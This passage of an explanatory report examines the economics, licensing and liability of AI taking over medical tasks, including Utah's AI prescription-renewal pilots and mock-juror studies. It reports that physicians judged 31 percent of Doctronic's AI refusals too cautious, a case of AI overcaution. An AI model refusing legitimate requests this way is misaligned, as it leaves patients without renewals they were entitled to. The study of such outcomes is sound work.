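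| Steps done by AI | Physician's minutes per step | Chance that the whole visit goes right | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.90⁴ = 66% | $66 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.95 × 0.93³ = 76% | $76 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.95² × 0.96² = 83% | $83 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95³ × 0.98 = 84% | $84 |
| 4 | none | 0.95⁴ = 81% | $81 |

As long as the AI can't do the fourth step, the physician becomes more valuable as the AI takes over the other three. The visit is still worth nothing without her, and its value with her rises from $66 to $84. Getting her own step right also matters more. At the start, one more percentage point of accuracy on one step added 73 cents to the value of a visit, because the other three steps often failed. Once the AI does those three, an extra point on her step adds 86 cents.

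The professional's value to the clinic drops abruptly when the AI learns the last step. The clinic can then get $81 from a visit without her, so her 20 minutes add less than $3 but cost $43. Her value may have risen for years before then, so rising pay is weak evidence that a profession is safe.

The clinic would let her go while the AI was still well below her 98 percent success rate on the last step. How long she stays depends largely on the cost of errors. If a failed visit costs only the lost $100, she stops being worth $43 once the AI gets that step right about 47 percent of the time. If each failure also does $200 of damage, the threshold is about 81 percent.

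Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude that automation can arrive in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. In the example, the clinic pays the physician $43 whether she does four steps or one, so it saves nothing on her pay until it can automate all her steps. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

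Their argument is theoretical, and it works best for jobs in which the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. Many of a physician's tasks aren't linked this way; a badly written insurance form doesn't spoil the examination. The worker also benefits only if the remaining step is scarce. If any friendly person could do it, the clinic can hire someone cheaper, and the $84 doesn't go to the physician. Applying the O-ring model therefore also requires asking, as Autor and Thompson do, which tasks are left.

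Dependence between steps can also lead a firm to give AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps before and after it, as Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Suppose a physician can do the middle of three steps in two minutes, at a cost of $4.34, while the AI's errors on that step would cost $5. She is cheaper for that step alone. But if she does it, she also has to check the AI's work before her step and again at the end, at $2.17 each time, for a total of $8.68. If the AI does all three steps and she checks once, the total is $7.17.

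Consistent with this idea, Demirer and colleagues found that firms were more likely to use AI for a step when they also used it for the neighbouring ones. A task that looks safe for humans when priced on its own can therefore be lost to AI because of its place in the workflow.

### Why firms often stop short of full automation

In the O-ring example, the AI's accuracy was fixed, but a firm can usually choose how much to spend on it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cheapest choice is often a system that does only part of a task. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, because removing the remaining errors takes ever more data and computing, but the labour it saves doesn't grow in the same way.

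In their model, the cost of a task with AI is:

Cost = [δ × (1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × labour cost without AI + cost of the AI system

δ is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, and r is the part of that share that it actually takes over, which rises with accuracy. Suppose a hospital spends $400,000 a year on reading one type of scan, and AI could in principle do 75 percent of the work. The remaining figures are also invented.

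| Accuracy of the AI | Part taken over (r) | Labour | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 90% | 50% | $250,000 | $20,000 | $270,000 |
| 95% | 70% | $190,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 |
| 99% | 90% | $130,000 | $150,000 | $280,000 |
| 99.9% | 100% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |

The hospital should buy the 95 percent system and keep its radiologists for the rest, because going from 95 to 99 percent would save $60,000 in labour but cost another $100,000.

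Li and colleagues derive r from the uncertainty that the AI removes. Psychologists have found that the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Choosing among 16 equally likely findings takes four yes-or-no questions, and choosing between two takes one. An AI that narrows 16 findings to two therefore removes three-quarters of the uncertainty and, by this logic, three-quarters of the radiologist's time on that decision. This estimate is probably optimistic, since a careful radiologist may look through the whole scan anyway to make sure that the right answer is one of the two.

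Researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurately each task must be done. If each firm built its own system, automation would be worth its cost for tasks that account for about 11 percent of the wages paid for this work, mostly through partial automation.

The share rises sharply if firms across the economy use the same system, because they split the cost of building it. Suppose 20 hospitals split the cost of the systems in the table equally. Each hospital would then pay $25,000 for the 99.9 percent system, bringing its total cost to $125,000. That system becomes the cheapest choice, as the total with the 95 percent system would be $192,500.

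Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often last rather than give way to full automation. The shared-system result makes this less certain for general-purpose language models, because customers in every field share the cost of these models and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Both push towards the bottom row of the table. Li and colleagues' model also holds wages, output and the set of tasks fixed, so it describes what one firm should do at today's prices and can't be used to predict the number of radiologists.

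The argument is stronger where more computing can't supply the missing accuracy. If the scan doesn't contain the information needed to settle a case, the system can't reach 99.9 percent, and somebody has to examine the patient.

### When cheaper work means more work

Automation that halves the human time a service takes doesn't necessarily halve the number of people who provide it, because customers may buy more of the service when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

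Suppose physicians provide 1,000 visits of 20 minutes, which take 333 hours. AI then halves both the physician's time and the price.

- If patients want 2,500 visits, they take 2,500 × 10 minutes, or 417 hours, and physicians have 25 percent more work.
- If patients want 2,000 visits, physicians work 333 hours, as before.
- If patients want 1,500 visits, physicians work 250 hours, a quarter less, even though use has risen by half.

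Use has to more than double for paid human work to grow, which requires a demand elasticity above 1. Autor and Thompson assume this for every occupation in their model. Otherwise, automating a profession's easy tasks could lower its pay, because professionals would produce more than customers wanted to buy.

The example makes growth look easier than it is because it assumes that the price falls as much as the physician's time. A routine office visit costs $95.19, of which $43.42 pays for her work. If free software halved her time, the cost of the visit would fall by $21.71, or 23 percent, because the clinic still has to pay for its rent and nurses. Use would still have to double to keep her hours steady, and a 23 percent price cut would double use only if the price elasticity of demand were about 2.7. Growth in demand can more easily preserve a profession's employment when the professional's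 time makes up most of the price, as it does for a private tutor.

In medicine, prices may hardly fall. Medicare sets its fees by regulation, and its efficiency adjustment exempts office visits. Insured patients also pay only part of the fee. Any extra demand would therefore have to come mainly from shorter waits and easier access. Where patients wait months for an appointment, a physician who needs half the time per visit can fill the time she saves with waiting patients at the same fee, which raises her income. Once the backlog is gone, further time savings reduce the need for physicians unless lower prices or new treatments bring in more patients.

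AI can also create demand for other professionals. In the Stanford study of care plans, the AI systems recommended more specialist referrals than the physicians did, so a clinic that needed fewer family physicians might send more work to cardiologists.

Growth in demand can't preserve professionals' work when the service no longer needs a human at all. If each visit takes ten minutes of a physician's time, ten times as many visits require ten times as many physician hours, but if visits take no physician time, more of them add no hours. In medicine, the law often requires some physician time whatever the software can do.

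## Who is allowed to do the task?

Every American state requires a licence to practise medicine. Even if a clinic calculates that AI could do its blood-pressure checks for $29.85 instead of $43.42, it may still need a licensed clinician to take responsibility for each one. The law also sets each licensed profession's *scope of practice*, the tasks its members may perform. A pharmacist's licence, for example, does not permit surgery.

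### Permission belongs to a person

A hospital physician usually has several credentials. Her medical licence comes from the state, and she can't practise without it. It covers medicine as a whole, so in principle a dermatologist may deliver a baby. Board certification comes from a private body in her specialty, which examines her after residency. It is voluntary, though many employers and insurers require it. Each hospital where she works grants her privileges, which list the procedures she may perform there.

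Hospital privileges come closest to permission for a task, but they are granted to a particular person. A hospital that lets one surgeon remove gallbladders has not given anyone else permission to do it. States license people partly because nobody can list in advance every problem a patient may bring to a clinic, so the state checks the person who will have to deal with those problems. It can also take away her licence if she behaves badly. Utah's statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, admits physicians from other states only if they have practised legally for at least 6,000 hours in the past five years, and software has no such hours, however accurate it is.

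Where the law requires a licensed human, AI can shorten the task but can't take it over. Even if the software were free and never wrong, the clinic would still pay the physician for the time she spends reading and signing the result. One minute of her time costs $2.17, almost seven times the price of running the frontier model for a whole visit.

However, the licensed human does not have to be a physician. A nurse practitioner with good software meets the legal requirement in many states, so physicians can lose a task to AI without any change in the law. Dranove and Garthwaite (2022) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain* that much of physicians' work could move to retail clinics in this way.

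### Why states license at all

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic defence of licensing in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Patients can't judge a treatment before they buy it, and often can't afterwards either, because they don't know whether they would have recovered anyway. So they have to trust the physician to act for them. If they can't tell careful physicians from careless ones, they won't pay more for careful ones, and a licence at least guarantees a minimum standard.

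Milton Friedman, who had studied physicians' pay with Kuznets, drew the opposite conclusion in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that control over licensing let the medical profession limit its own numbers, which raised prices. He preferred certification, under which the state tells the public who has passed a test but lets others work too.

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger tried to measure the effect of licensing on pay in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013). About 29 percent of American workers in their survey needed a government licence, and licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. They might earn more because they are better or because they are scarcer, so the gap fits both accounts. But government certification, which also signals quality and lets people without it do the work, came with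 a much smaller gain. This gives Friedman some support, though people who choose licensed jobs may differ from others in ways the survey missed.

### What happened when nurse practitioners could do more

The rules for nurse practitioners give a better test, because states relaxed them at different times. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner and three co-authors compared states. Where the law stopped nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs on their own, a routine check-up for a healthy child cost 3 to 16 percent more. Physicians earned more in those states and nurse practitioners earned less. The researchers found no difference in infant mortality or malpractice premiums, but these are crude measures of quality, and few check-ups affect either.

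Mundinger and colleagues (2000) measured quality more directly in a randomised trial that assigned 1,316 patients in New York to nurse practitioners or physicians with the same authority and the same kind of patients. After six months the two groups were about equally healthy, though among patients with high blood pressure, diastolic pressure was slightly better in the nurse practitioners' group (82 against 85). Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that after states let nurse practitioners practise independently, people had more routine check-ups and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage. Chan and Chen's finding that nurse practitioners cost more overall came from emergency departments, where the cases are harder and more varied.

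For routine care, some of the old restrictions seem to have raised prices without protecting anyone. But nurse practitioners have years of clinical training and can examine the patient, so their results are weak evidence about whether software would be safe. Those results are better evidence about prices, which fell only modestly. Medicare pays a nurse practitioner who bills in her own name 85 percent of the physician's fee, or about $81 for the $95 visit, no matter how much less than a physician she earns.

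### Utah suspends the rule

Utah has let software renew prescriptions, a task that the law reserves for clinicians. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state suspends particular rules for one company and monitors the results. Doctronic's chatbot began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The software itself does not get a licence. The division makes a similar promise to any clinician who serves as the named prescriber for the AI's renewals without dealing with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended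 once, by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes an AI system that renews prescriptions. The patient pays a $4 service fee and uploads an identity document, a selfie and a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew only drugs on a list of about 190 common ones, which excludes controlled substances such as opioids, and it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

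Utah has since approved several other services, and the table lists two of them beside Doctronic. Legion Health's price comes from PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, and Nolla Health's comes from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams |
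| Patient pays | $4 per renewal | $19 a month | From $4.99 a month |
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10 percent a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because no clinician has previously prescribed the drug to the patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system chooses only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured questions, and cannot treat severe acne or prescribe pills. Two other approved pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans, had not started by October.

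The review stages largely determine what such a service costs to run. If a physician takes two minutes to check a renewal, and that time costs $4.34, then checking every renewal costs more in physician time alone than Doctronic's $4 fee. Checking after the renewal instead of before gets patients their pills sooner, but the company saves money only when the physician checks a sample.

### What the pilot has found so far

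Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two approved. Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals too cautious.

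Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72, including about two that neither physician would support. It would refuse 28, about nine of them needlessly. Each refusal goes to a physician, so once she checks only a tenth of approvals, refusals make up about four-fifths of her cases. One of Doctronic's founders said the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save money but remove some of the caution that makes the early figures look safe.

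The pilot mainly measures how often Doctronic's own physicians agree with its AI. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it failed to ask about something. Drug Topics (2026) published a related objection, that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and Doctronic's system can't. Utah has started an independent evaluation. It also set a stricter standard for Legion, which must reach more than 98 percent agreement in its first stage and more than 99 percent in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 percent would not meet either threshold.

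The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that no serious safety incidents had been reported after about three months, but that outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. With so few patients, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. That is 12 in 1,000 for 250 patients, and 2.4 in 1,000 for the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages. To rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 patients without a serious error. Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after the partnership began.

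### The argument over access and safety

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The board argued in its April letter that a renewal isn't clerical work, because someone has to check whether the dose still fits, whether a new drug interacts with the old one and whether the patient still needs the treatment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without those checks, people may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Perrone (2026) adds in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five-member board overseeing the program consists of AI specialists, with no doctors.

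The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later set up a working group with the board. The office makes its fullest case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Research links failure to take prescribed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. The office also questions whether ordinary renewals are as careful as the board's letter implies, since covering physicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense one emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

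According to the memo, the weak point is that Doctronic sees which drugs a patient has collected but may not see her laboratory results or physicians' notes, which matter most in chronic disease, the kind the pilot treats. The office nevertheless decided not to require access to records, since that would exclude many patients without a regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking about bleeding before every renewal of certain blood thinners.

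Both sides are partly right. A $4 renewal is probably better than none for a patient who would otherwise run out of pills, even if it is less thorough than a good physician's. But if the patient already sees a physician regularly, it may remove the one occasion when someone would have noticed a problem. It isn't yet clear from the pilot which kind of patient uses it more, and the office admits that it has no robust evidence of benefit.

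Other states have the legal means to follow. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where it is unsettled who oversees clinical AI, and Fierce Healthcare adds Wyoming. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says the biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, not policy.

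### What a state can't waive

Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe them. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in 2023 and again in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had approved or cleared it. State and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals in July 2026, according to Perrone.

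The FDA's rules also depend on whether a clinician is involved. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis for its advice and doesn't analyse medical images. In January 2026 guidance, the agency relaxed this further by tolerating software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption. The same tool can therefore avoid federal review when it advises a physician but need it when it advises the patient directly.

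Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. So far the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots therefore depend on the FDA continuing to hold back.

Some states have restricted AI instead. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* by the law firm Quarles. California has prohibited AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. Quarles also points out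 that a pharmacy in another state can't be sure whether a renewal issued by AI in Utah is valid in its own state.

### Could software hold a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah has already crossed the line of "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state calls it. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for physicians, who face years of tests and supervised training. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists a similar model among four long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police the system as it does physicians. The other options rely on physician collaboration, clinical trials or monitoring throughout the software's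 life.

A supervised period is probably the more useful half of this idea. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well their users did, whereas a supervised period would test the system on real patients. It would have to be far longer than the Utah pilots to detect rare errors, but software can handle as many patients in a month as a resident sees in years.

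A licensed model would differ from a licensed physician. A physician's skills change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight, so the state would have to decide which updates need a new residency. A physician's error harms her own patients, while every copy of a model may make the same error. Suspending the model's licence would cut off all its patients at once, which could make a regulator reluctant to do it. But one licence would cover as many copies as patients wanted, and most of the scarcity that Friedman complained about would disappear for that task.

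Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI* proposes that regulators stop requiring a clinician once an AI system is at least as accurate as the average clinician, adds no health risk and gives patients results they can understand and act on without a physician's help. Because states don't license medical devices, these systems could compete nationwide. The accuracy test is reasonable where the answer is easy to verify, as with a retinal photograph, but it is much harder to apply to a consultation, where there is no agreed standard for what the average clinician would have got right.

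### Who pays when no clinician is involved

Being allowed to do a task doesn't mean being paid for it. Medicare pays physicians and a list of other professionals, and software isn't on that list. Medicare therefore pays nothing under code 99213 for an office visit that an AI system conducts alone, even if the patient gets the same advice.

Medicare pays for some automated tests. Since 2022 it has had a national price for software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a physician reading them. The billing code has practice-expense units but no physician-work units, which means Medicare treats the AI as equipment. If it priced an automated blood-pressure check the same way, the clinic would lose the $43 for the physician's work and recover only the cost of the software and staff.

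CMS is also trying to pay for results. Its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 and due to start in July 2026, pays for improvements in conditions such as high blood pressure and doesn't require a set number of visits. An organisation could use AI for much of the work and keep the savings. But it must enrol in Medicare and appoint a physician as clinical director, so a licensed person remains responsible for the program even if she never sees most of the patients.

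Private insurers' negotiated rates, like Medicare's fees, don't fall just because AI saves a clinic labour, and Paragon points out that the clinic has no reason to ask for less. Insurers could push harder, but they have tried to overrule physicians with algorithms before. Dranove and Garthwaite describe how, from the 1980s, insurers refused to pay for care that didn't meet computerised criteria. In a 1998 survey, 60 percent of physicians reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on their decisions. Many states made insurers liable for malpractice, and by the early 2000s the reviews were only advisory.

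The Utah services charge patients directly instead of billing insurers. This is easy for a $4 renewal, about a tenth of the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit with a physician. Direct payment would not work for treatment that costs thousands of dollars, and Utah's slides list reimbursement among the open questions.

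## Who pays when the AI is wrong?

If Doctronic's AI renews a prescription it should have refused, the patient can sue, because Utah suspended its licensing rules for the pilot but not her right to compensation. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older law on careless doctors and faulty products.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the two do not interact. Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. Suppose the clinic's AI gives the same answer during a blood-pressure check, the physician approves it, and the patient faints on the stairs and breaks her hip.

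### What the patient has to prove

To win a malpractice case, the patient has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The physician owed her proper care. Nobody will dispute this, since she is the physician's patient.
- **Breach.** The physician's care fell below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same field would have done in the circumstances.
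- **Causation.** The breach caused the injury. The clinic might argue that she fainted because of Covid and would have fallen anyway.
- **Damages.** She suffered a real loss, such as hospital bills or missed pay.

A physician who takes proper care and still gets a bad result owes nothing. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, and a jury decides whom to believe. Most cases settle before trial, but the size of the settlement depends on what the lawyers think a jury would do. German courts rely more on an independent expert whom the judge appoints, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

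### Whom she can sue

The physician is the easiest to hold liable, because she approved the advice and any prescriber should know about this interaction. Blaming the AI would help her only if a competent colleague would have relied on it too. In general, a physician is safest from liability if she follows standard care whatever the AI recommends. She departs from that standard if she follows an unusual recommendation that harms the patient, but she has probably met it if she chooses the usual treatment instead, even if the patient does badly. She therefore has little legal reason to accept the AI's advice in the cases where it might improve on normal practice.

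The standard of care can change as physicians' habits change. Etkin and Joralemon expect that physicians may eventually face claims for not consulting AI. Before then, they may face claims for not asking patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their drugs. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it.

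The clinic is usually liable for the mistakes of its employees. A hospital can sometimes avoid liability because many hospital physicians are independent contractors, though not if it led patients to believe they were its own staff. The patient could also argue that the clinic was careless in choosing the AI, and the clinic would reply that it checked the system as thoroughly as others do. The clinic might recover the money from the developer if their contract allows this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise health-care organisations to negotiate such terms carefully. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's proposed liability framework of October 2026 targets the clauses developers use to pass the cost on.

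The developer has the most ways to avoid liability. The patient could claim that it was negligent or that it sold a defective product. A defect claim is attractive because a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every care, but most courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health-care software. They have tended to see it as a service that advises a physician, who makes the decision. Developers also write into their licences that the decision is the physician's. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023, a clinic used the software to help screen patients for heart disease. As Black explains in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the licence left the final reading and diagnosis to the clinic, so the developer owed the patient no duty of care on those points.

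A developer may also invoke the *learned intermediary doctrine*, a rule from drug cases. Under this rule, a drug company that has properly warned the prescribing physician doesn't have to warn each patient, because the physician is supposed to pass the warning on. Legal scholars question whether a physician can fill this role for an AI system whose reasoning she can't see.

All these defences weaken or disappear if the patient gets the advice directly from a chatbot. The developer can't say that a physician made the decision, and Etkin and Joralemon note that courts have consistently held manufacturers responsible to the patient when there is no intermediary. In May 2025 a federal court ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court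 could review the ruling, so it has limited weight as a precedent.

A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in a California court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the court has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT. If he wins, a developer whose AI replaces a physician on a task will have to count the physician's liability as one of its own costs.

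### A few dollars a visit

Medicare already pays for liability through the malpractice part of each fee. AAPC's *What Are Relative Value Units (RVUs)?* gives that part's average share as 4.295 percent, which would be about $4.09 of the $95.19 office visit. The true amount is probably lower, because it depends on the estimated risk of each service and a routine visit carries less risk than surgery.

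It also varies widely by place. In 2021 the local index for malpractice costs was 0.296 in Wisconsin and 2.702 in the New York City suburbs, so the same $4.09 would become $1.21 in Wisconsin and $11.05 in those suburbs.

A clinic can calculate the extra liability from using AI the same way as expected harm, by multiplying the rate of extra errors by their average cost. If a harmful error costs $300,000 on average and the AI causes one more such error per 100,000 visits than the physician would, the extra liability is $300,000 ÷ 100,000 = $3 a visit. The table compares this with the other amounts.

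| | Cost per visit |
|---|---|
| Inference, at the illustrative price | $0.20 |
| Liability, one extra error in 1,000,000 visits | $0.30 |
| Liability, one extra error in 100,000 visits | $3.00 |
| Malpractice part of the fee, at the average share | $4.09 |
| Liability, one extra error in 10,000 visits | $30.00 |

If the AI makes one extra error per 100,000 visits, liability costs 15 times as much as inference and equals about three-quarters of the malpractice part of the fee. Liability and inference cost the same at one extra error per 1.5 million visits, so below that rate a cheaper model saves more than a safer one.

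A single clinic can't tell which row of the table applies to it. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a physician who sees 4,000 patients a year would see one error every 25 years on average. To rule out a rate that high, a clinic would need about 300,000 visits without an error, which would take that physician 75 years. Only a developer or an insurer that pools records from many clinics could measure the rate.

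The clinic pays the $3 cost of harm only if patients claim, and how often they succeed depends on the law as well as on safety. Suppose physicians injure 5 patients in 100,000 visits, but only one can prove carelessness and collects $300,000, which comes to $3 a visit. Over the same number of visits, an AI system injures 3 patients, and 2 of them each collect $300,000 because product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. That comes to $6 a visit, so the safer system costs twice as much to insure. If courts keep shielding software from liability, the AI could instead look cheap because injured patients would bear the cost themselves.

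### Whom jurors blame

Early experiments suggested that following an AI system's advice protects a physician. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

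Physicians who accepted a standard recommendation scored 5.77, and those who rejected it and gave the unusual dose instead scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, those who accepted it scored 5.09 and those who rejected it scored 4.55. Giving the standard dose therefore did not protect physicians in that case, contrary to what traditional law would predict. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found the same pattern among Americans, with smaller gaps. German physicians, who could serve as court experts, also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice.

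Bernstein and colleagues asked what happens when the AI finds something that the physician misses. Their 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a sign of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed:

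| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often it misses them | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient in the lung cancer case when the AI had flagged the cancer. In this case too, participants judged less harshly when they were told about the AI's errors.

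The added blame that Bernstein calls an "AI penalty" doesn't necessarily leave radiologists legally worse off with AI. Suppose the AI flags half of the bleeds that a radiologist would otherwise miss, and every missed bleed goes to trial. Without AI, she loses about 56 of 100 cases. With it, she loses 25 of the 50 cases in which the AI also misses the bleed, and 73 percent of the cases in which she dismisses a correct warning. Because a bleed she catches leads to no lawsuit, she loses fewer cases overall if she heeds more than about 15 percent of the AI's correct warnings.

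The cost is more likely to appear in her other cases. Courts never hear about the scans on which she rightly overruled the AI, so only the disagreements in which the AI was right can hurt her. Her safest response is to order a follow-up scan after every AI alarm, even a doubtful one, and the patient and insurer pay for those scans. The Stanford study found that AI systems already recommend far more tests than physicians do. Fear of a lawsuit would make it harder for physicians to remove the unnecessary ones.

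In a follow-up study, mock jurors blamed a radiologist less often if she had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's warning. Researchers told the 282 jurors that an AI system had flagged a brain scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found nothing. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53 percent if she had also read it beforehand.

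A second reading costs more than it would save in lawsuits, at least on the numbers used here. If one scan in 100,000 leads to such a claim, at $300,000 each, lowering the chance of losing by 22 percentage points is worth 66 cents a scan. That pays for 18 seconds of the family physician's time at $2.17 a minute. The hospital would need a better reason to pay for a second reading, such as the bleeds it catches.

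None of these participants heard expert witnesses or argued with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The direction of the results is more trustworthy because it was the same across several experiments.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, because they think the physician controls the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A person with little power to control an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from high-profile accidents and the press coverage of them.

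The physician who approved Paxlovid with verapamil doesn't fit the description, because she had the facts and the training to catch the error. The description would fit her better if the AI had given a plausible answer that depended on laboratory results missing from the record, and she had no way of knowing. It also fits a clinician whose name goes on hundreds of AI prescriptions a day. Utah has promised not to discipline clinicians who do this for Doctronic's renewals, but that doesn't protect them from lawsuits.

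### Insurers and physicians try to limit their share

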